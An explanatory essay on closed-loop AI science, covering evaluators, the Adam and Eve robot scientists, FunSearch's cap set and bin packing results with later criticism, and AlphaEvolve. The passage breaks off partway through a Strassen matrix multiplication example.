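# Closed-loop AI science: linking machine-generated hypotheses to automated experiments

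## What a closed loop is and why automatic testing matters

In automated science, a closed loop is a system that proposes something to test, runs the test, and uses the result to decide what to propose next, without a person relaying the result. The *candidate* is what the system proposes, such as a program, a hypothesis, a molecule or a laboratory protocol. The *evaluator* tests the candidate and returns a score or verdict. Researchers have built such systems since the early 2000s, at first for yeast genetics and drug screening. Since 2023, many of these systems have used large language models to write the candidates, and some of those have improved on the best results that mathematicians had found by other means.

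A geometry problem from the essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* has all the parts of a closed loop. The task is to find the smallest hexagon that holds eleven regular hexagons with sides of length one. A candidate is an arrangement of the eleven, and the evaluator is a short program that checks for overlaps and measures the enclosing hexagon. The system proposes an arrangement, runs the evaluator on it, and stores the arrangement with the measured size. The next proposal starts from the stored results.

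In general form, with D for the growing record of candidates and results:

```
D ← what people already know (possibly nothing)
repeat until the budget of tests runs out:
    x ← propose(D)       pick a candidate in the light of D
    y ← evaluate(x)      run the test, get a score or verdict
    D ← D ∪ {(x, y)}     record the candidate with its result
return the best-supported answer in D
```

Because *propose* takes D as input, the hundredth candidate can depend on the previous ninety-nine results. Without that dependence, the system just generates a list of candidates and tests them, which is not a closed loop even if it is fully automatic.

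In mathematics and software, x is usually the thing one wants, and it is scored directly. In laboratory science, one wants a hypothesis, x is an experiment that bears on it, and the system has to judge its hypotheses against all of D. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system. A language model writes several rival mechanisms for, say, an enzyme reaction. The system picks an experiment for which the rivals predict different outcomes, adds the outcome to D and refits the rivals. The argument against using a fixed dataset is that several mechanisms can fit the same limited data equally well and then fail elsewhere. If the data lack the conditions under which the rivals differ, no analysis will separate them, but a closed loop can collect the missing observation.

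### Why unreliable proposals can still be useful

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It assigns probabilities to possible next fragments and produces new text by drawing from them, one fragment at a time. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. Such a model can write a program or a hypothesis in seconds, but it can write a false statement as fluently as a true one.

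Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. Three attempts gave three different dates, all wrong. Their explanation of such errors is statistical. Consider the apparently easier task of sorting statements into valid ones and errors, when half are valid and half are random errors. Any language model can serve as a sorter: count a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. The model's rate of *generating* errors then obeys

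err ≥ 2 · err_sort − |V|/|E| − δ

where err_sort is the share of statements it sorts wrongly, |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid statements and of plausible errors, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are out of line with the real frequencies, which is little after the first stage of training. For birthdays there are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the middle term is small. For a birthday that never appeared in the training text, sorting is close to a coin toss. The model will therefore make errors even if its training text contained none. If a fifth of the birthdays appear exactly once in that text, one should expect errors on at least a fifth of birthdays. A model that always answered "I don't know" would escape, and later training could push in that direction, but most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a blank, so guessing pays.

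For facts of this kind, the bound also gives a reason to doubt the easiest remedy, which is to have the model check its own work. Where training gave the model no pattern to learn, it is as bad at telling true statements from false ones as it is at writing true ones. A useful check has to add information the model lacks, for instance by running the program or doing the experiment.

With a good outside check, a low success rate is tolerable. If one proposal in a thousand is good and the evaluator never errs, 5,000 independent proposals have about a 99% chance (1 − 0.999^5000) of including at least one good one. The bad ones waste computing time but don't reach the final answer. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar approach. The researchers' system, FunSearch, drew on the order of a million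 samples from a model they chose for speed over quality.

This calculation changes quickly if the evaluator makes mistakes. If it wrongly passes one bad candidate in a hundred, the same 5,000 proposals yield about five good candidates mixed with fifty bad ones. Drug screening has long had this problem. Few compounds in a chemical library work against any given target, so it is hard to design a first screen without an appreciable number of false hits, as Williams, Bilsland and colleagues (2015) explain in *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs*. Laboratories therefore have to retest the hits with slower, more expensive methods. The calculation also overstates the proposer's contribution. Proposals from one model resemble each other, so 5,000 of them are worth fewer than 5,000 independent tries, and an evaluator can only select among the candidates it gets.

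### When people do the testing

An open-loop system writes hypotheses or research plans and leaves the testing to people. For years researchers judged such systems by asking experts or other models to rate the ideas. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) went further by recruiting 43 language-processing researchers to carry ideas out. Each researcher had three months to work on a randomly assigned idea, which came from either a human expert or a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. They spent about a hundred hours each, and expert reviewers scored the finished projects without knowing where the ideas had come from.

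Before the projects began, reviewers gave the model's ideas a higher score for expected effectiveness than the human ideas, 6.0 against 4.8 on a ten-point scale. Afterward, the model's ideas scored 4.1, while the score for the human ideas had barely changed. The overall score fell by 2.0 points for the model's ideas and 0.6 for the human ones. The study establishes that reviewers initially overrated the model's ideas, but not that the human ideas were better, because with only 43 projects the final difference between the groups is not statistically significant.

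The model in that study is old, but newer models show the same weakness. *IdeaTaste* (2026) collected more than 90,000 proposals from six current models, which worked from the literature up to 2025, and compared them with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The proposals had not been tested, so the comparison still relied on expert opinion. In blinded review, they trailed the human papers least in presentation and most in expected success.

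Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, removed the human testers. Six models read recent papers and proposed 415 small experiments, forecasting whether each would pass a threshold and ranking them by promise. A separate model then attempted every one, including those at the bottom of the rankings. Three model auditors' verdicts, combined with a search for earlier work, put 194 of the 415 down as sound, valuable and new, which is a respectable yield. The rankings added little. A model's first choice matched the auditors' favorite more often than a random pick would, but Kanke could not show that it did better than simply taking the experiment the model had written down first. The auditors were themselves language models, so the count of 194 deserves some caution. Still, if models can produce worthwhile experiments but cannot reliably say beforehand which ones they are, much of the sorting falls to the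 tests. (Kanke's set-up was automatic but not a closed loop, since no result fed into a later proposal.)

### Kinds of evaluator

What a loop can achieve depends heavily on its evaluator, and five kinds are common. An *exact checker* tests the candidate against the definition of the problem, as with the hexagons. A *formal proof* is an argument that comes with the candidate, written so that a program such as Lean can check every step. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, observed that mathematicians already check model-written proofs this way, and that programmers check model-written code with unit tests, which run it on chosen inputs. Unit tests are exact for those inputs but guarantee nothing about others. A *simulator* is a computer model that stands in for the real system. A *physical measurement* comes from an instrument, an experiment or a group of human subjects. A *model acting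 as judge* is a language model that reads the candidate and grades it.

They differ in cost, delay, noise (how much the result varies when nothing relevant has changed), and how close they come to measuring what one wants to know. The entries below describe typical cases, and most have exceptions.

| Evaluator | Cost | Delay | Noise | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact checker | Very low | Seconds to minutes | None | Complete, if the definition captures the problem |
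| Formal proof | Low once someone has written the proof | Seconds to hours | None | Complete for the formal statement, which may differ from the intended one |
| Simulator | Low to moderate | Seconds to days | Usually low | Only as good as the model of the system |
| Physical measurement | High | Hours to years | Often high | Ranges from a protein in a dish to a patient |
| Model as judge | Low | Seconds to minutes | Moderate, with systematic bias | Weak: an opinion about the candidate |

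*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* has a similar list of what makes a task easy for AI to learn: agreement on what counts as good, fast checks, many checks at once, low noise, and scores that rank candidates by degree. It defines low noise as a tight correlation between the check and the quality of the solution, which combines noise with closeness. It is better to separate them, because repeating a measurement reduces noise but doesn't change how closely the score matches the aim. A loop searches for whatever scores well, so any gap between the score and the aim can lead it to candidates that exploit the gap.

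Drug discovery shows the trade-off between these properties within a single field. According to Williams and colleagues, computational tests are cheap and fast and need no physical sample, but no computer can simulate a living system in full. Tests on an isolated protein directly measure action on the intended target but give little information about toxicity or whether the drug enters cells. Tests on whole cells are more realistic but usually reveal less about how the drug acts. Williams and colleagues describe even their own assay in living yeast as "a *model* of what we really are interested in", which is whether a drug kills malaria parasites without harming the patient. Some fields have no cheap, fast tests. *TasteBench*, a set of tests for predicting the taste of plant-based foods, exists because food developers have no fast simulation and must pay panels of tasters.

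A judge model is cheap to run and can grade anything. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gave models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and compared their preferences with those of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance and an estimated 77% for another human researcher. That may be enough for a rough first filter, but it is weak support for using the model in a loop that will pick the top scorer out of thousands.

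### Evolutionary search

Many loops use evolutionary search for the *propose* step. The system keeps a population of candidates, chooses parents with a preference for high scores, and makes new candidates by altering one parent (mutation) or combining parts of two (crossover). It then scores the offspring and removes the low scorers. In the algorithm above, *propose* takes good entries from D and varies them. This doesn't require anyone to understand why one variant scores higher than another. The system must sometimes choose lower-scoring parents too, or the population soon fills with near-copies of one candidate that no small change improves, and the search misses better candidates that are less similar.

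In *Genetic Programming* (1992), Koza applied the idea to computer programs, evolving them against a measure of fitness instead of writing them by hand. According to IEEE's *Genetic programming*, the method represents each program as a tree, so both its structure and its contents can change. Random changes to a tree are made without regard to the code's meaning, and many of them break the program. FunSearch replaces these random changes with a language model, which can read two good programs and write a third that draws on both.

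### From robot scientists to language models

Programs that reason about science are much older than closed loops, which also run experiments. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) traces such programs back to DENDRAL, which worked out chemical structures from instrument readings in the 1960s. BACON later found algebraic laws in data that came from simulated experiments or were entered by a person. Most programs of this kind neither ran their own experiments nor fed results back into their models.

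*Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (King, Whelan and colleagues, 2004) describes a system that closed the loop with a laboratory robot. The system formed hypotheses about what yeast genes do, grew yeast strains with particular genes missing, discarded the hypotheses that the growth contradicted, and repeated the cycle. Its method of choosing experiments was competitive with human choices, and it cost a third as much as always choosing the cheapest experiment and a hundredth as much as choosing at random. The task was to rebuild parts of a biological pathway that the team had already modeled, so the system rediscovered known facts.

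Its successor Adam, which the group commissioned at the end of 2005, looked for new ones. Biologists knew that yeast had certain enzymes but not which genes encoded them. For each enzyme, Adam looked up the genes that encode it in other organisms and searched the yeast genome for similar sequences. Each match became a hypothesis that the yeast gene encoded the enzyme. Adam then used a logical model of yeast metabolism to deduce which nutrients should change the growth of a strain without that gene. Its robots grew that strain and normal yeast with and without those nutrients. Adam could start up to a thousand experiments a day, each typically lasting four days.

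Sparkes and colleagues report that Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and confirmed 12. The team verified three of Adam's conclusions by hand and found support for six more in the existing literature, which makes those six more credible but less new. At least one conclusion seems to have been wrong. Adam's growth tests supported the idea that a gene named YIL033C codes for the enzyme glutaminase, but the gene also helps regulate metabolism, which could explain the same growth pattern. Adam's model of yeast could not represent this kind of regulation. More replicates would not have exposed the mistake, because it came from this gap in the model and not from noise. People also supplied much of the science. Biologists at the University of Cambridge helped build the yeast model and designed the basic format of the experiments, according to the university's *Rusty C3PO*.

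Eve, which followed in 2009, screens compounds for potential drugs. It tests part of a chemical library, retests the hits, learns to predict activity from chemical structure, and uses those predictions to choose the next batch. Its best-known finding is that TNP-470, a compound others had investigated against cancer, strongly inhibits an enzyme of a malaria parasite. Eve found this by screening and retesting compounds, without the learning cycle. Williams and colleagues ran the full cycle for three rounds of 96 compounds, but their evidence that it saves money comes from a computer simulation using recorded results and assumed costs.

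Both robots drew their proposals from narrow sources, Adam from a hand-built model of one organism and Eve from a library of compounds. Language models can propose candidates in any field that people write about, so the harder task is now evaluating them. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Fang, Zitnik and colleagues, 2026) links progress to how easily candidates can be tested. In mathematics and program search, checking a candidate takes almost no effort, and systems that generate and score candidates in great numbers have improved bounds on problems that had been open for decades. In biomedicine, each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative, and the paper describes the loop from hypothesis to experiment and back as "still often anecdotal".

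## FunSearch: searching for programs instead of answers

FunSearch set the pattern that most later program search follows. Researchers at Google DeepMind and outside collaborators published the system in December 2023, and its name is short for searching in the function space. To find a large set of points with some property, FunSearch proposes a short function rather than a list of points. A fixed program uses that function to build the set, and the evaluator measures the set.

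### One turn of the loop

A person first writes three pieces of code. The *evaluate* function scores a candidate's output. The *skeleton* contains the parts of the solution method that people already know how to write, and leaves one function open. The third piece is a starting version of that function, which can be trivial. For cap sets, the main example below, it always returns 0.0.

Each turn, the system builds a prompt from two earlier versions of the function in its database. It lists the lower-scoring one first, as priority_v0, and the other as priority_v1. It then adds the opening line of priority_v2, and a language model writes the body. Romera-Paredes and colleagues used Codey, a code-writing model built on Google's PaLM 2, with no extra training for the task. An evaluator puts the new function into the skeleton, runs the program on the chosen inputs and scores the output. It discards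 programs that crash, return something invalid or exceed the time or memory limits (30 seconds and 2 gigabytes for cap sets). The rest enter the database with their scores and may appear in later prompts.

Scoring a program can take minutes on some problems, so FunSearch runs in parallel, typically with 15 samplers that call the model and 150 evaluators (140 in the paper's supplement) on ordinary processors. The team estimates that reproducing an experiment with two million samples would take about two days and cost $800 to $1,400 in cloud computing.

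### How the system picks parents

FunSearch divides its programs among ten islands, subpopulations that evolve separately. Each prompt uses two programs from one randomly chosen island, and the new programs generated from them are added to that island. Every four hours, the system clears the five islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with only the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island. This shifts time from lines of search that have stalled to better ones.

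Within an island, programs with the same *signature* form a cluster. The signature is the list of a program's scores on all the test inputs, for instance the sizes of the cap sets it builds in several dimensions. Two programs with the same average can therefore sit in different clusters, because one does well in low dimensions and the other in high ones. To pick a parent, the system first draws a cluster i with probability

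P_i = exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T), where T = T₀ · (1 − (n mod N) / N)

Here s_i is the cluster's overall score, n is the number of programs on the island, T₀ is 0.1 and N is 30,000. This is Boltzmann selection, named after the distribution in physics. The temperature T controls how strongly the draw favors high scores. It falls steadily from 0.1 toward zero as 30,000 programs are added to the island, then resets to 0.1 and falls again.

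With these settings, the draw can strongly favor the highest-scoring clusters. If the score is the size of a single cap set, a cluster that is better by one vector is e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely to be drawn, even at the highest temperature. Most of the variety then has to come from the separate islands and from differences between programs in the same cluster. When the score is an average over many inputs, the differences between clusters are smaller, and weaker ones have a realistic chance of being drawn.

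All programs in the chosen cluster have identical scores, so the system uses length as a tie-breaker and favors shorter programs. The printed formula for this step has a sign error. It enters lengths as negative numbers, which makes the denominator negative, so taken literally it would favor longer programs. On the natural reading, lengths are scaled to between 0 and 1, and the shortest program in a cluster is at most 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as a parent as the longest.

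### Cap sets: from 256 to 512

A *cap set* is a collection of vectors of n digits, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different vectors add up to the zero vector. Vectors are added digit by digit modulo 3, so 1 + 2 = 0 and 2 + 2 = 1. Three different vectors that add up to zero lie on a line, and in every position their digits are either all equal or all different. The problem is to find the largest cap set in each dimension n. Mathematicians know the maximum size only up to dimension 6, where it is 112. Dimension 8 has 6,561 vectors and around 3^1600 possibilities to search, too many to try one by one.

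The skeleton that Romera-Paredes and colleagues wrote for this problem is a plain greedy procedure:

```
solve(n):
    C ← empty set
    compute priority(v) for every vector v of n digits
    repeat until no vector remains:
        take the remaining vector with the highest priority
            (if there is a tie, the first in dictionary order)
        add it to C
        remove every vector that completes a line with two members of C
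    return C

evaluate(n): return the number of vectors in solve(n)
```

Any priority function that runs produces a valid cap set, so a bad function only makes the set smaller. The skeleton can also produce the largest cap set, because a function that gave 1 to that set's members and 0 to all other vectors would rebuild it. FunSearch's success depends on whether a function short enough for the model to write can come close to that size.

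The starting function gives every vector the same priority, so the procedure considers them in dictionary order. In dimension 2, it takes 00 and then 01, which rules out 02. It then takes 10, which rules out 20 and 22, and finally 11, which rules out 12 and 21. No vectors remain, so the result is the four vectors made of 0s and 1s.

The same happens in every dimension. Three different 0/1 vectors never lie on a line, because in any position where they differ, one of them would need a 2. Every vector that contains a 2 lies on a line with two earlier 0/1 vectors, one made by changing all its 2s to 0 and the other by changing them all to 1. The procedure therefore returns exactly the 0/1 vectors, of which there are 2^n. That is 8 in dimension 3, where the maximum is 9, and 256 in dimension 8.

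Before FunSearch, the largest known cap set in dimension 8 had 496 vectors and came from a complex combination of smaller cap sets. FunSearch found one with 512 in 4 of 140 runs. In lower dimensions it matched the largest known sizes, which are the maximum possible up to dimension 6. In these runs, the function sets all priorities before the procedure adds its first vector, and the team was surprised that such a simple class of functions did so well. Letting the priorities depend on the vectors already chosen did not improve the results.

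The researchers then worked out the structure of the 512 vectors. The first 128 that the procedure added contained no zeros, the next 256 had four nonzero digits, and the last 128 had five. Those first 128 are exactly half of the 256 zero-free vectors in dimension 8, and the code contained a clue to which half. It compares three pairs of mirrored positions, and the set contains the zero-free vectors whose digits match in at least two of those pairs. The researchers found similar rules for the remaining vectors and wrote down an explicit construction, which resembles the one for the 112-vector set in dimension 6 that Raymond Hill found in the 1970s.

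### Admissible sets and the symmetry in the code

Mathematicians care more about how fast the largest cap set grows with dimension than about its size in any single dimension. If c_n is the size of the largest cap set in dimension n, the *capacity* C is the limit of c_n^(1/n) as n grows. Any cap set gives a lower bound on C, because joining every vector of one cap set to every vector of another produces a cap set in the combined dimension. The starting function gives a bound of 2. The new 512-vector set in dimension 8 gives 512^(1/8), about 2.181, which is lower than the 2.196 from Hill's set, so FunSearch needed a different approach to improve the bound.

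That route uses *admissible sets*, with which Yves Edel had reached a bound of 2.2173 in 2004. An admissible set A(n, w) is a collection of vectors of n digits, each 0, 1 or 2. Each vector has exactly w nonzero digits, and no two vectors have them in the same positions. Any three different vectors must also have a position where their digits are 012, 001 or 002 in some order. Each vector's digits specify which of three small cap sets to use in each block of coordinates, and the rule about triples prevents lines between the sets built from different vectors. If every possible choice of w positions occurs, the admissible set is full-size and is written I(n, w). The improved bound for all dimensions thus came from finding one finite object, as *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) points out.

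In *New Lower Bounds for Cap Sets*, Tyrrell (2022) had raised the bound to 2.2180 with a SAT solver, a general-purpose program for satisfying logical constraints. FunSearch again used a greedy skeleton and a constant starting function. It found a full-size I(12, 7) in three of five runs, which raised the bound to 2.2184.

The team then read the function that had built the set. The function loops over twelve positions, but it uses only the remainder when a position's number is divided by 4, and it compares only digits four or eight places apart. The positions therefore fall into four groups of three, and rotating the digits within a group leaves the priority unchanged. To make the pattern easier to see, the team had FunSearch evolve the function further, with a tiny penalty for each high-priority vector that the greedy procedure had to skip. A check showed that the set was symmetric too, which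 the function's symmetry didn't guarantee because skipping vectors could have broken it.

The team therefore narrowed the search by rewriting the skeleton to consider only symmetric sets. Up to rotation, a group of three digits has just seven usable forms, so for n = 24 the pool of strings to rank shrank from 3^24 (about 282 billion) to 7^8 (about 5.8 million). The new search produced a full-size I(15, 10) and then a partial A(24, 17) with 237,984 vectors, which raised the bound to 2.2202. The SAT solver, running 1,024 instances in parallel for at least 50 hours each, got no further than I(11, 7), even with Tyrrell's hand-made restrictions.

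The closed loop alone raised the bound by 0.0004. The other 0.0018 came after people read the code and changed the task, so most of the improvement depended on a step that FunSearch did not automate.

### Why short programs may favor structured answers

The A(24, 17) set takes 5.7 million digits to write out in full, but the function that generates it takes about twenty lines. Romera-Paredes and colleagues think program search can reach such large objects because of this compression. Short programs can describe only the tiny share of possible sets that are regular enough to compress. Searching over short programs therefore avoids nearly all the bad answers if the good ones are regular, but it can't reach good answers that are irregular. The team describes FunSearch as looking, in a loose sense, for answers with low *Kolmogorov complexity*, which is the length of the shortest program that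 outputs an object.

The symmetry gives the idea some support. Fewer than 1% of full-size I(12, 7) sets are symmetric, yet all three that FunSearch found were. But three is a small sample, and the team also mentions another possible explanation, which is that a model trained on human code tends to write code with human-like regularities, whatever its length.

Davis (2024), in *Using a large language model to generate program mutations*, a review of FunSearch, calls Kolmogorov complexity a red herring. If FunSearch were really minimizing Kolmogorov complexity, it should produce something like a program of about 40 lines that tries every collection of vectors. That program finds the true maximum in any dimension, but nobody would want FunSearch to produce it because it would run practically forever.

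Davis is right about the technical term, which ignores running time. The looser idea still holds, because the evaluator's time limit rules out exhaustive search and leaves programs that are both short and fast. The source of the pressure toward short programs is less clear. The explicit preference for short parents is mild and applies only between programs with equal scores. Codey may itself tend to write concise code, but Davis knew of no evidence for this.

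### Bin packing

Bin packing is the problem of fitting items of various sizes into as few fixed-size bins as possible. In the online version, each item has to go into a bin as it arrives, before anyone knows what comes next. Two standard rules are *first fit*, which uses the first bin with enough room, and *best fit*, which uses the fullest bin with enough room. FunSearch started from best fit and evolved a function that scores every bin for the incoming item.

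The tests used two families of problems. In the first, OR1 to OR4, item sizes are spread evenly between 20 and 100, each bin holds 150, and the number of items rises from 120 to 1,000. The second draws item sizes from a Weibull distribution, a humped curve common in models of scheduling, and has 5,000 to 100,000 items. The scores below are the percentage by which the number of bins used exceeds a lower bound on the optimum, so lower is better.

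| Test set | FunSearch | Best fit | First fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR1 (120 items) | 5.30 | 5.81 | 6.42 |
| OR2 (250 items) | 4.19 | 6.06 | 6.45 |
| OR3 (500 items) | 3.11 | 5.37 | 5.74 |
| OR4 (1,000 items) | 2.47 | 4.94 | 5.23 |
| Weibull (5,000 items) | 0.68 | 3.98 | 4.23 |
| Weibull (10,000 items) | 0.32 | 3.90 | 4.20 |
| Weibull (100,000 items) | 0.03 | 3.79 | 4.00 |

During the search, the evaluator used only instances with 120 items for the first family and 5,000 for the second. The advantage grew on larger instances, which is good evidence that the rules hadn't just adapted to the training instances. But every test drew its items from the same distribution as the training instances. *Beyond the Hype* (Sim, Renau and Hart, 2025) tested the heuristics on 6,064 instances from 12 other datasets. Best fit ranked first overall, FunSearch's best OR heuristic ranked second, and the Weibull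 heuristic ranked last on every dataset.

Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, worked out why the rules win where they do. The OR heuristic places an item where it leaves a gap of at most 7 units. If it can't, it picks a bin where the item leaves more than 21. No item is smaller than 20, so no item can fill a gap of 15, and avoiding such gaps helps if many items are still to come. With fewer than 90 items, best fit does better on average. The Weibull heuristic follows much the same principle, though its code was so opaque that they had to find this out by experiment.

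They turned that principle into a rule with two adjustable thresholds. After a few minutes of tuning on a laptop, the rule used 0.71% fewer bins than FunSearch's heuristic on the first distribution and 0.12% fewer on the second. They concede that knowing something better than best fit existed may have helped them. They also found no earlier work on these distributions. FunSearch had therefore beaten general-purpose rules at a specialized task that nobody seems to have tried before, which is useful in practice but much weaker evidence of discovery than the cap set results.

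### Davis's criticism and what followed

Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, found the results moderately interesting but thought the excitement about them was unwarranted. Davis was partly criticizing the publicity. In Google DeepMind's announcement, *FunSearch*, Fawzi and Romera Paredes (2023) promised to extend the system to "a variety of society's pressing scientific and engineering challenges", and Davis saw essentially no reason to expect that to work.

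Later work mostly supports Davis's view of the size of the mathematical advance. The best upper bound on the capacity is about 2.755, so raising the lower bound from 2.2180 to 2.2202 closed about 0.4% of the gap. That was still three times the progress of the previous two decades. Tyrrell had already warned that finding more admissible sets by computer was unlikely to raise the lower bound significantly, and had calculated that this method could not exceed 2.233 with the six-dimensional cap sets then in use. *X-evolve* (2025), which also used a language model to search for programs, found an admissible set of 1,270,863 vectors that raised the lower bound by 0.0001.

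The larger gains since then have come from new constructions. *Beating Product Constructions for Linear Equations Over Finite Fields* (Hametner and Tyrrell, 2026) extended Edel's approach and showed that the growth rate from any finite cap set can be improved in higher dimensions. *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets* (Lu, 2026) then proved a bound of 2.2292. Earlier constructions needed building blocks without lines, but Lu allows lines in the blocks and removes them later. This bound exceeds FunSearch's by 0.009, about four times FunSearch's own improvement.

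Davis also stresses how little information the language model needs. It is given two functions and a blank to fill in, but not the greedy procedure or the evaluator, so even a model with superhuman mathematical ability would have no opportunity to use it. Davis's description is nearly accurate, although the skeleton opens with a comment about finding large cap sets, which may have given the model a hint. Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe the model as a source of varied, syntactically correct programs with "occasionally interesting ideas".

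The model was useful even with little information about the problem, as figures that Davis obtained from the team show. In the best run on I(15, 10), which has 3,003 vectors, the starting function produced a set that was 1,161 vectors short. The shortfall was 468 after 840 calls to the model and 75 after about 88,500 calls, and the set was complete after 1.73 million. A version that used random, hand-designed changes instead of the model had to generate over a million programs before it came within 800 vectors of a complete set. A model trained on code evidently produces changes that are much better than random ones.

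Davis found the discovery of the symmetry most interesting, and gave "99.99% of the credit" for it to Jordan Ellenberg, the team's cap set expert. The percentage is rhetorical, but a person did have to recognize the pattern and see how to use it. FunSearch contributed by expressing its answer in code that a person could read, and Davis agrees that an opaque system could not have led to the same exchange. This does not settle whether such code amounts to an explanation.

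Davis's forecast has held up less well. Davis ranked FunSearch among the "most niche and least promising" ways to apply AI to mathematics and said it might be a one-off. By December 2024, the method had worked in programming contests that reward the best approximate answer. Human programmers wrote the backbone of a solution, and a model evolved the function that guided it. According to an update to Fawzi and Romera Paredes's announcement, the results could beat those of the top percentile of competitors. Herrmann and Pallez found many papers that improved on the search procedure, but none that built on the bin packing heuristics.

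### Where the method applies

Romera-Paredes and colleagues say FunSearch works best under three conditions. The problem needs an efficient evaluator. The score has to measure degrees of improvement, because a bare pass or fail doesn't show which failed attempts came closer. And a person has to be able to write a skeleton that isolates the part to evolve. Satisfying as many logical clauses as possible meets the second condition, because the score can be the number of clauses satisfied, but theorem proving does not, because it is unclear how to score an incomplete proof.

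Davis accepts the list of conditions under which FunSearch works best, but suspects that it doesn't work at all without them, and adds that a good solution must exist in the form the skeleton prescribes. A greedy procedure with fixed priorities happened to be enough for cap sets, but researchers can rarely know in advance whether a skeleton will be enough. AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor, relaxes the condition about the skeleton by evolving whole programs.

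## AlphaEvolve: evolving whole programs

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025, about a year and a half after FunSearch. While FunSearch could change only one short function inside a skeleton that a person had written, AlphaEvolve can rewrite files hundreds of lines long, in any programming language, so users don't have to pick out one promising function in advance. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) reports a new way of multiplying small matrices, improvements on other mathematical problems, and changes that Google adopted in its data centers and model training.

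### One pass of the loop

The user supplies a description of the problem, a starting program and an *evaluate* function that returns one or more scores. The starting program has to run, but it can be very poor. AlphaEvolve then repeats these steps:

```
parent, inspirations ← sample(database)
prompt  ← build(parent, inspirations)
edit    ← generate(prompt)          a language model writes the edit
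child   ← apply(edit, parent)
results ← evaluate(child)
add (child, results) to the database
```

Novikov and colleagues illustrate the steps with a program that trains an image classifier. The system samples a parent program to improve and other programs to serve as inspirations. In the example, the parent's classifier labels 86.2% of images correctly and the inspiration's 79.6%. The prompt contains the code and scores of both programs, along with a request for a new idea. The model's response is that the parent's network is too small and should have six processing blocks instead of three, along with a different optimizer (the routine that adjusts the network during training).

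The model writes each change as a passage copied exactly from the parent program, followed by its replacement, so it doesn't have to reproduce hundreds of unchanged lines in a long file. If the program is short, the model can write out the whole file instead. The system applies the change, trains the new classifier, and stores the new program with its scores. Many of these cycles run at the same time, because the team cared more about the total number of ideas tested than the speed of each test.

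### What the user can set up

Users mark each block of code that AlphaEvolve may change with a comment at its start and another at its end. They can mark several blocks in an existing codebase without reorganizing it. The code outside the blocks is the skeleton. It includes the *evaluate* function, so AlphaEvolve can't change the test for its candidate programs.

The user also decides whether the evolving program builds the answer directly, as FunSearch's functions did, or is a search algorithm that looks for it within a fixed time. Novikov and colleagues suspect that direct construction suits highly symmetric answers, which short programs can describe, and that search algorithms suit irregular ones. In many of their mathematical problems, each new search algorithm started from the best answer its predecessor had found, so early algorithms could specialize in large improvements and later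 ones in fine adjustments.

The team considers it feasible to use about 100 hours of computing to test one candidate, but testing a thousand candidates this way would take 100,000 hours. Users can therefore set up an *evaluation cascade*, a series of increasingly difficult tests in which only promising candidates reach the next stage. Suppose a one-minute test passes a tenth of the thousand candidates, a one-hour test passes a tenth of those, and the last ten get the full 100 hours. The total is then about 1,100 hours. However, a program that does badly on small cases but well on large ones never reaches the full test.

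The evaluator can return several scores at once, which helps when the user wants, for example, a circuit that is both smaller and less power-hungry. Novikov and colleagues found that extra scores often improve results even when only one matters. They suggest that programs that do well by different measures tend to work differently, so a prompt that includes several such programs leads the model to more varied ideas. A model acting as judge can also grade properties that are hard to compute, such as simplicity.

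Prompts can include equations, instructions and whole research papers. AlphaEvolve can also have a language model write instructions for later prompts. It keeps these instructions in a separate database and evolves them alongside the programs. Two models write the edits to the programs. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is faster, writes most of them, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally suggests better ones.

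The database keeps its programs varied by combining islands with an idea from MAP-Elites, an algorithm that sorts candidates by their features and keeps the best of each kind. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as examples of such features. A long program can therefore stay in the database even if a short one scores higher.

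People still have to state the problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints and working out which scores would lead the system to valid solutions. They often realized what they had left out only after seeing early results. The loop runs without a person, but people may have to restart it many times with a better evaluator.

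### How it differs from FunSearch

Novikov and colleagues compare the two systems' typical behavior as follows.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Part that changes | One function of 10 to 20 lines | Whole files, up to hundreds of lines |
| Language | Python | Any |
| Time to test a candidate | At most 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many accelerator chips at once |
| Samples from the model | Millions | Thousands |
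| Effect of a stronger model | None | Better results |
| Prompt | Earlier programs | Earlier programs, scores and background material |
| Scores to optimize | One | One or several |

AlphaEvolve's longer prompts largely address Davis's objection that FunSearch gave its language model too little information about the problem. In the team's own tests, background material and a stronger model both improved the results. Because AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples, slow tests become practical, including those for tuning software on real hardware. But it still needs an evaluator, and Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that require manual experiments.

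### Matrix multiplication as a tensor decomposition

AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns the number of multiplications needed to multiply two matrices. For two 2 by 2 matrices A and B, the usual method computes each of the four entries of the product C from two multiplications, for example c11 = a11·b11 + a12·b21. That makes eight in all. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven:

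```
m1 = (a11 + a22)(b11 + b22)        c11 = m1 + m4 − m5 + m7
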